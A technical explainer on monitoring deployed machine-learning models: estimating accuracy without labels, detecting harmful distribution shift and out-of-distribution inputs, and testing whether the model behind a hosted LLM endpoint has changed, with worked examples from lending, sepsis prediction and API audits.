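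Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on new data without needing the model's probabilities to be accurate. The monitoring team takes labelled old data that the model did not train on and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model was right on 95% of these cases, the threshold is set so that 95% of them are above it. The accuracy estimate for new data is the share of new cases above the same threshold, so if only 88% are above it, the estimate is 88%. ATC assumes that the old threshold still fits the new data, which has tended to hold in experiments but is not guaranteed in general.

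Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the better version of ATC misestimated accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for the average-confidence method. It did much worse on images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. On four datasets of this kind, its average error was 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 when the subtypes were familiar. An estimate that is off by 18 points is of little use to a lender trying to detect a five-point rise in errors.

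In the lender's table, the same applications produce the same probabilities, so ATC's accuracy estimate would stay at 95% while the true accuracy fell to 60%.

### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Many different models may fit the lender's past loans equally well. If their predictions for this month's applications differ, the lender can't tell from the past loans which predictions are right, and has little reason to trust its own model over the others.

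Detectron (2023) uses this idea to test for harmful covariate shift. It looks for models that still perform well on the training data but disagree with the deployed model on new inputs, and treats unusually high disagreement as a warning. According to *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), Detectron needs the original training data and further training during deployment, which goes beyond black-box access.

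Nguyen and colleagues developed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both requirements. It has three stages, which they call train, calibrate and deploy:

1. The developers train the model with a special last layer that produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores. The average gives the model's normal answer, while random draws give the answers that slightly different models might have given.
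2. They take many small batches of old inputs that the model did not train on. For each batch they draw many sets of alternative answers, measure how often each set differs from the normal answers, and record the highest rate. These maximum rates show how much disagreement is ordinary.
3. Once the model is in use, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alert if the result falls in the top 10%, or another chosen fraction, of the recorded rates.

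D3M's last stage needs neither labels nor training data. But D3M requires white-box access because it adds a layer to the model, so the lender cannot use it on a model it rents.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M for problems with two classes. With enough training data, its false-alarm rate is close to the chosen level. Given enough new inputs, it also reliably detects harmful shifts if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old. If harm occurs without such a rise, the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. This failure is more likely when the model is poorly trained. The analysis assumes that the correct answers for given inputs have not changed, so it does not cover the concept shift in the lender's table.

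Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets with shifts that were known to harm the model. These were heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected set of small photographs, and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. With the significance level set at 10%, the detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 cases were:

| | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
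|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M's results on heart disease data varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. On the same data, an ordinary classifier two-sample test detected 98% of the shifts from 50 cases, but this test does not separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

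All the shifts in the table were harmful, so these results don't show whether the methods ignore harmless ones. A test on hospital records gives some evidence. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied the monitors to the records from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alerts compared with the other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change. Both tests used stored records rather than a model in use on a ward.

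### Changes in how the model uses its inputs

Some shifts are harmless because they affect a field the model hardly uses. Feature attribution methods measure how much each field contributed to a prediction. The best-known measure is the Shapley value. Each field gets one, and together they add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes these values for old and new data and compares them with a classifier two-sample test. If the lender records each applicant's web browser but the model ignores it, the browser's value is always zero, so a change in browsers does not cause an alert.

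The method can also find changes that separate tests on each input miss. In one simulation with 50,000 cases from each period, two inputs became slightly correlated while their individual distributions stayed the same. KS tests on the inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

A change in attributions doesn't mean the model has become less accurate. Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they would be identical in both rows of the lender's table. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not overcome the impossibility results. For tree-based models they use TreeSHAP, which relies on the structure of the decision trees and so needs white-box access. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) also considers LIME, which needs only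 query access because it estimates attributions by sending the model altered inputs. LIME works best if the service returns probabilities.

### Tracking errors as labels arrive

The lender will eventually learn how some of its loans turned out. Podkopaev and Ramdas use such labels, whether immediate or delayed, in a test that can detect any kind of harmful shift, including concept shift. They compute an upper limit U on the old error rate from old labelled cases. As new labels arrive, they update a lower limit L on the new error rate, and raise an alert once

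L > U + ε

where ε is the rise in errors that the user is willing to tolerate. The lower limit remains valid however often the lender checks it. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two limits. Black-box access is enough, since the test uses only the model's answers and the labels.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how much harm the shift does. Suppose the lender has 1,000 old labelled loans with an error rate of 5%, tolerates a rise of five percentage points, and allows each limit a 5% chance of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average by chance, puts U at 8.9%, so L has to exceed 13.9%. For a single check, that takes about 22 new labels if the observed error rate is 40%, about 400 if it is 20%, and nearly 12,000 if it is 15%. Repeated checking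 requires more labels, though the tighter bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend reduce the number. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 old labels and up to 2,000 new ones in their simulations. They also distorted images of handwritten digits and tested for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, though it would probably trouble people the least, and someone looking through the inputs might well have dismissed it.

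When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can delay an alert. If the lender's model had an error rate of 5% for a year and 40% afterwards, the average would take two months to pass 10%, even with a label for every loan. Starting a new test at regular intervals reduces this delay, but it gives only the same weaker guarantee as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

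Loan defaults also appear in the labels sooner than repayments, because a borrower can default in the third month but a loan counts as repaid only when it ends. The default rate among the first labels is therefore too high. The lender can avoid this by labeling every loan at the same age, for example by whether the borrower missed a payment in the first six months. The measured error rate will still cover only approved loans, because the lender won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

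A small number of labels can go further in combination with predicted ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model, which may be a language model, to predict labels for the unlabelled cases. They then use the true labels to correct the resulting bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

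error rate from predicted labels on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate from predicted labels) on labelled cases

Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 12% on 10,000 unlabelled loans. On 100 labelled loans, the predicted labels give 10%, but the true labels give 15%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%.

The limit on false alarms holds even if the predicted labels are poor, although poor labels can make the estimate noisier and delay an alert. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with fully label-free methods, whose guarantees depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check. Their method still needs true labels for a random sample of each period's cases, so the lender's early defaults would not qualify.

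### A sepsis model checked against outcomes

Nguyen and colleagues cite the Epic sepsis model when they argue for monitors that warn users about failing models. Epic Systems, a US health-records company, supplied the model to hospitals to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

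Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a random stay with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This doesn't show that the model got worse after release, because it may never have worked well at this hospital, and differences in how researchers define sepsis may explain part of the gap.

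The hospital could not have discovered this from the alert rate. A model that caught 80% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flagged about 14% of the other stays would also have flagged 18% of all stays.

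## Flagging single inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges one input at a time, ideally before anyone acts on the model's answer, while a drift detector compares many records. Each can miss a problem that the other catches. If a 19-year-old applies to the lender with a listed income of $40 million, probably because of a typing error, the application is unlike anything in the old loans, but one case in 10,000 barely affects the population stability index. The student campaign changed the mix of applicants, but no single application was strange because the lender had seen many short credit histories before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that autonomous systems need to detect both unusual single inputs and shifts in the data as a whole.

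An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a cutoff. A lender, for example, could send flagged applications to a loan officer instead of relying on the model.

### Scores that need no internals

A classifier computes a raw number z for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

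*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the classifier's highest class probability as a confidence score and treats inputs with low scores as suspect. This requires grey-box access. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

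Three other scores work with black-box access:

- **Nearest-neighbour distance.** The monitoring team runs its own encoder on the new input and on a reference set of normal inputs, and measures the distance from the new embedding to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour in the set. It can set the cutoff so that only 1% of other normal inputs exceed it. This fixes the false alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown.
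- **Perplexity under a separate language model.** The team runs a second language model over the text and records the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is exp(−average log probability). A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking one of 20 equally likely options. High perplexity marks unusual text.
- **Disagreement among repeated answers.** The team sends the same question several times, or in different words, and compares the answers. If three answers out of five are "yes" and two are "no", 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree.

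Researchers compare repeated answers mostly to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of that field, describes checks that reword a question and test whether the answers stay consistent. It also warns that a model's stated confidence is not always reliable. Disagreement between answers is an imperfect sign that a question is unfamiliar, because a familiar question may have several good answers and a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

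A monitor that sees only a model's inputs and outputs usually cannot compute two well-known scores. The energy score is −log Σ exp(z_j), which requires the logits z_j, not just the probabilities. Logits of 2 and 0 produce the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, about 88% and 12%, but the energies are −2.1 and −12.1. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for the nearest class, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary. It requires white-box access. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) notes that work on out-of-distribution detection typically assumes full access to the model's internals, which closed models do not offer.

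### Measuring a detector, and the problem of rare events

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, the same area under the curve reported for the sepsis model. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing again gives 50%.

The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, describes performance at one cutoff, but papers define it in two opposite ways. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, choose the cutoff that catches 95% of harmful prompts and report the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) chooses the cutoff that accepts 95% of normal images and reports the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. The paper's method reduced this share from 34.7%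 to 4.3% in one test, though the cutoff still flags 5% of normal images.

A 5% false alarm rate is a serious problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalous prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- true alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alerts: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

Only about one alert in 527 is true, a precision of about 0.2%. For half the alerts to be true at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one normal prompt in 10,500. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the numbers of normal and anomalous inputs differ greatly, and they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for their proportions.

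### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Using confidence to distinguish digits from this noise still gave an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore argued that confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even if the number is misleading.

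The ranking was weaker when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. A program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech had an average confidence of 93% on words from blogs, and the AUROC for telling them from newspaper words was only 61%. The AUROC was 80% for words from tweets.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores of this kind won't solve the problem. A classifier's confidence measures how sure it is which of its known classes an input belongs to. A model that distinguishes cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what separates both from an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that the model uses to recognise dogs, the model may confidently call it a dog. The model may also have low confidence on a photograph of a cat and a dog together, even though the photograph comes from the same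 source as the training images.

They tested 14 image classifiers, with cutoffs that accepted 95% of normal images. Scores based on the logits or probabilities missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also tested a language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The same kinds of score missed more than 92% of the sentence pairs from each of two other datasets. But one of those datasets poses the same task, so the model may have judged many of its pairs correctly, and missing those pairs would then do little harm.

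Distances between activations can similarly fail to flag an unfamiliar input when its activations resemble those of a training class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

A separate encoder trained on a much wider range of data will distinguish more kinds of input, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 combinations of features that best identified one unfamiliar dataset, they detected that dataset better but others worse. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on labelled examples of normal images and a difficult unfamiliar set could not fully separate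 the two.

Adding an "anything else" class to the model helps only if the examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

### High likelihood does not mean familiar

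A density model learns how probable each possible input is, but flagging inputs to which it assigns low probability can miss unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several such models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

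A biased coin helps to explain this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads. But anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because nearly all real sequences contain about 600 heads. Those sequences form the *typical set*. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that flags inputs whose likelihood is well above or below what is expected of normal data. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues object that different definitions of typicality can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

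They also derive a more basic objection from Bayes' theorem. The probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

A density model estimates only the denominator. In one example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A bad model that places the normal data far to the left scores higher values as more suspicious, and its AUROC is about 92%. The bad model does better because the unfamiliar values happen to be higher than most of the normal ones.

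### Whether a detector can learn the task

In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied whether any method trained only on normal inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar ones nearly as well as the best available rule, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one setting, this is possible only if the available rules include every conceivable rule except, at most, the one that calls everything unfamiliar. If any other rule is missing, every remaining rule will make errors on some combination of normal and unfamiliar data, and the same combination defeats them all. Practical methods choose from a much narrower set of rules.

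Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results are far more pessimistic than practical experience. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring uniform learnability, which means that a single bound on the number of training examples must hold for every problem. If the number may vary from problem to problem, several of the negative results become positive, but a monitoring team may not know in advance how many examples it needs.

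### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

The lender can compare an application with the loans it used to build its model. A company that rents a language model usually can't make this comparison because it doesn't know what data the model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that even researchers find it hard to define truly out-of-distribution data when the training data are so vast. Its experiments therefore start with a model trained from scratch on simple stories with almost no typing errors, so that misspelled words are reliably unfamiliar to the model.

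Other researchers try to infer what a model has seen. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for models that process both images and text, uses the training data of open models to estimate, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open-source models have an overlap of no more than 5% between their training data and a set of unusual images. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*, developed a way to test whether a text was in a model's training data using only inputs and outputs. However, a text can be absent from the training data and still be ordinary, such as a newly written email about a late delivery.

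New questions don't necessarily make a model fail either. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested a language model with 14 billion parameters on clues from the US quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The model answered 67% of about 530,000 clues correctly, and did only slightly worse on clues broadcast after its training data ended, though many of those may have asked about older facts.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one that differs from a set of examples of normal use, called the deployment reference. This avoids the question of what was in the training data. Under this definition, a poem sent to a bank's mortgage chatbot could count as OOD even though the underlying language model was trained on poems.

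### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Ganguly and colleagues developed T3, which uses this kind of reference to detect harmful prompts. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts from three sets of instructions for AI assistants and ran them through three text encoders. For each new prompt, T3 uses each encoder to compute four measures of how the prompt's nearest neighbours relate to the safe examples, then combines the 12 numbers into one score. It doesn't require access to the chatbot's internals or any examples of harmful prompts.

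On six collections of toxic text, the better version of T3 wrongly flagged between 2% and 19% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of the toxic ones. Most existing filters did much worse. On six collections of adversarial and other difficult prompts, the false alert rate was 17% for one and between 45% and 88% for the other five. Even the best result, 2%, would produce about 20,000 false alerts in a million safe prompts.

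The toxicity results may also be too optimistic. The safe test prompts came from the researchers' own safe collection, while the toxic ones came from other datasets, several of which consist of tweets. T3 could therefore do well by recognising tweets rather than toxicity, and a test on harmless tweets would help to rule this out. Two of T3's four measures also depend on a prompt's neighbours among the other prompts under test, so its score for one prompt can change with the rest of the batch. Results from batches with many harmful prompts may therefore not hold for live traffic in which harmful prompts are rare.

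Saghir showed how much such incidental differences can matter. One score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but mostly by detecting length. When Saghir compared messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Matching lengths also reduced the score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455 on a collection of prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training.

Another score, which measured distance from the normal examples, ranked hateful tweets as *more* normal than the others, with an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain useful information. The distance score failed because average squared distance has two parts:

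average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread around that centre

Suppose normal inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so their average squared distance from 0 is 100. If unfamiliar inputs cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, their average squared distance from 0 is only 25 + 1 = 26. Most of the unfamiliar inputs are therefore closer to 0 than a typical normal input, and look more normal when judged by distance, even though their own mean is 5.

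Saghir's scores used the internals of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the reversal did not always occur. In ten further comparisons, five scores were better than chance and five were inconclusive. But the formula applies to any distance from a reference, so a black-box monitor with its own encoder could have the same problem.

Perplexity can also miss unfamiliar text that is easy to predict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) measured the perplexity of a summarisation model's own outputs. The scores for familiar and unfamiliar articles overlapped heavily, and the model's summaries of articles from an unfamiliar news collection had lower perplexity than its summaries of articles from the collection used to train it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models,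 if a model makes a confident and correct prediction on a long enough input, there is another input on which it is wrong with almost no sign of uncertainty. Both results concern a model's perplexity on its own output. Measuring perplexity with a separate model avoids relying on the deployed model's confidence, but easily predictable text would still score low.

Access to a model's internals helps more on some tasks than on others. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's internal representation of each token. This reduced the false positive rate, measured at a 95% true positive rate, from 27.84% to 4.67% for a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% for translation.

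### A validated operating range as the reference

An operator can also check whether an input falls within the conditions where someone has confirmed that the model works. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to function its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring this domain from comparing inputs with the training data.

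They illustrate the difference with a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its operating range includes distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and sideways angles of up to 4 degrees, which a monitor can check from the aircraft's other sensors without looking inside the model. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set fell within that range, so a monitor that used the whole set as its reference would have accepted conditions outside it.

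The lender could validate its model for loans of up to $50,000 and annual incomes between $15,000 and $300,000. The $40 million application would be out of range, and so would an application from the partner's app that gave a monthly income of $4,000. The lender doesn't have to guess what unfamiliar data will look like to set up such an alert. An out-of-range input is by definition outside the model's tested conditions, though the model's answer may still be right.

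Simple limits can miss unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as a very large loan for someone with a very low income. They also miss changes in anything they do not measure. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to their test images but left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so their range check could not detect the damage. To detect it, they used a second monitor that compared properties such as brightness and saturation with those of the training images.

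For a language model, the range might be the languages, subjects and document lengths that testers covered. Length is easy to check, but deciding whether a prompt is about mortgages requires another classifier or encoder, which is subject to the same kinds of error as the scores above.

A model can also be wrong about an input well within the range of its training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, since the best detector of unfamiliar inputs may not be the best detector of errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard partly to avoid defining "out of distribution". But the standard requires correct answers for the test cases, which the lender has only for old loans.

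## Testing whether the model behind an endpoint has changed

A company that rents a language model can send the same prompt in March and June and get different answers, because the provider controls which model runs behind the endpoint. Suppose the lender uses a hosted model to read payslips and return each applicant's annual income in a fixed format. If the results change, the provider may have changed the model while the payslips stayed the same.

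Providers have many reasons to change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions fine-tuning the model to resist new attacks, quantizing it (storing its weights with less precision, which saves money), switching to a smaller model at busy times and moving the model to other hardware. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to every request, also changes the answers. On three occasions in 2025, X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, attributed two of the alterations to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

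A customer may want to know whether anything behind the endpoint has changed, whether quality has fallen, or whether it has fallen on the customer's own task. Repeatedly sending a fixed test query, called a canary prompt, can detect a change, but judging quality also requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study compared known versions rather than detecting an unannounced change. In one task, judging whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

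Those figures come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The original test used only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made a change in behavior look like a loss of ability. When they added 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that all four models were about equally bad at the task.

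The revised test still shows a large fall, perhaps because its composite numbers were easier to recognize than those Narayanan and Kapoor used. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any composite with a prime factor below 30.

Much of the fall also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version did, but the June version just gave an answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap.

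In the code-writing test, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it ran exactly as returned. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so its answers failed whether or not the code was correct. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes this change in behaviour from a loss of capability, but acknowledges that such a change can break a customer's product. If the lender's model starts writing "The applicant's annual income is" before the number, the software that reads the number may fail.

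### Comparing samples of text

Because a model's answers vary anyway, the customer needs many of them from before and after the suspected change.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, asked models to write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They reduced each text to simple features, such as its word count or how positive it sounded, and compared the distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Word count was the most sensitive feature. To imitate a change partway through data collection, they also mixed texts from two OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count distinguished mixtures that differed by 3% in 97% of cases, but never those that differed by 2%.

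The method also detected a new system prompt that instructed Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to ignore a statement that it was "the darkest and saddest" language model ever. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. A similar statement that it was the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The direction of the shift was therefore a poor guide to the content of the new prompt.

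*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs far fewer texts because it compares whole answers. The test measures the difference between old and new answers by maximum mean discrepancy, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If each word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" match in three positions out of four. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

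In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of 10 answers per snippet. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in their word choices). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, so canary prompts can reveal changes unrelated to their subject.

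In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have. The weights of a closed model aren't public, but a customer can compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the original model was the advertised one.

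### One token and its probabilities

If the service returns probabilities, a single output token provides much more information than its text alone. Log-probability tracking relies on these probabilities, which makes it a grey-box method. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20.

These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the computation depends slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests in each period and computes

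S = average over tokens of |old average − new average|

If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.6 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0, S is 0.15. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

To compare methods, they made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models, removed some of their weights or added noise to them, by amounts ranging from tiny to drastic. The area under the curve (AUC) shows how well each method distinguished the altered models from the originals:

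| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the top two scores overlap, so the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. The costs are for one answer per prompt each hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test used 10 answers per prompt from each version, so a monitor collecting answers at that hourly rate would need about 10 hours of data from the new version.

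They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly over more than four months, following each one for a little under three months on average, and collected over 1.7 million responses. To limit false alarms from hourly testing, they compared adjacent windows of 24 responses and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Chutes had 11, Fireworks 9, Nebius 7, Lambda 6, Azure 2, and Crusoe and xAI one each. OpenAI, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek had none, although the DeepSeek result covers only one endpoint for about a month. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

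Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

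Few customers can use this method because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. It can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

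These prompts are sensitive because of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among its possible tokens. If tokens A and B have logits z_A and z_B, and the temperature is T, the odds of A over B are

exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

When two tokens, A and B, have equal logits, they are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises A's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in favor of A become exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, so A appears almost every time. A prompt for which A's logit is already 2 higher than B's can't reveal the update at this temperature, since the answer will be A before and after it.

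In exact arithmetic, the most likely tokens would almost never tie perfectly. Real services round their numbers, which can create ties, and the small fluctuations that affect log probabilities can tip a near tie either way. As a result, some prompts produce different answers even at a temperature of zero.

B3IT works in two stages:

1. The customer sends many random one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these border prompts 50 times as a reference.
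2. At each later check, the customer sends five border prompts three times each and compares the shares of the answers with the reference. If a prompt used to split evenly between A and B and now always gives A, half of the probability has moved.

Three samples from a single prompt can be misleading, because even if A and B are still tied, all three answers will match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

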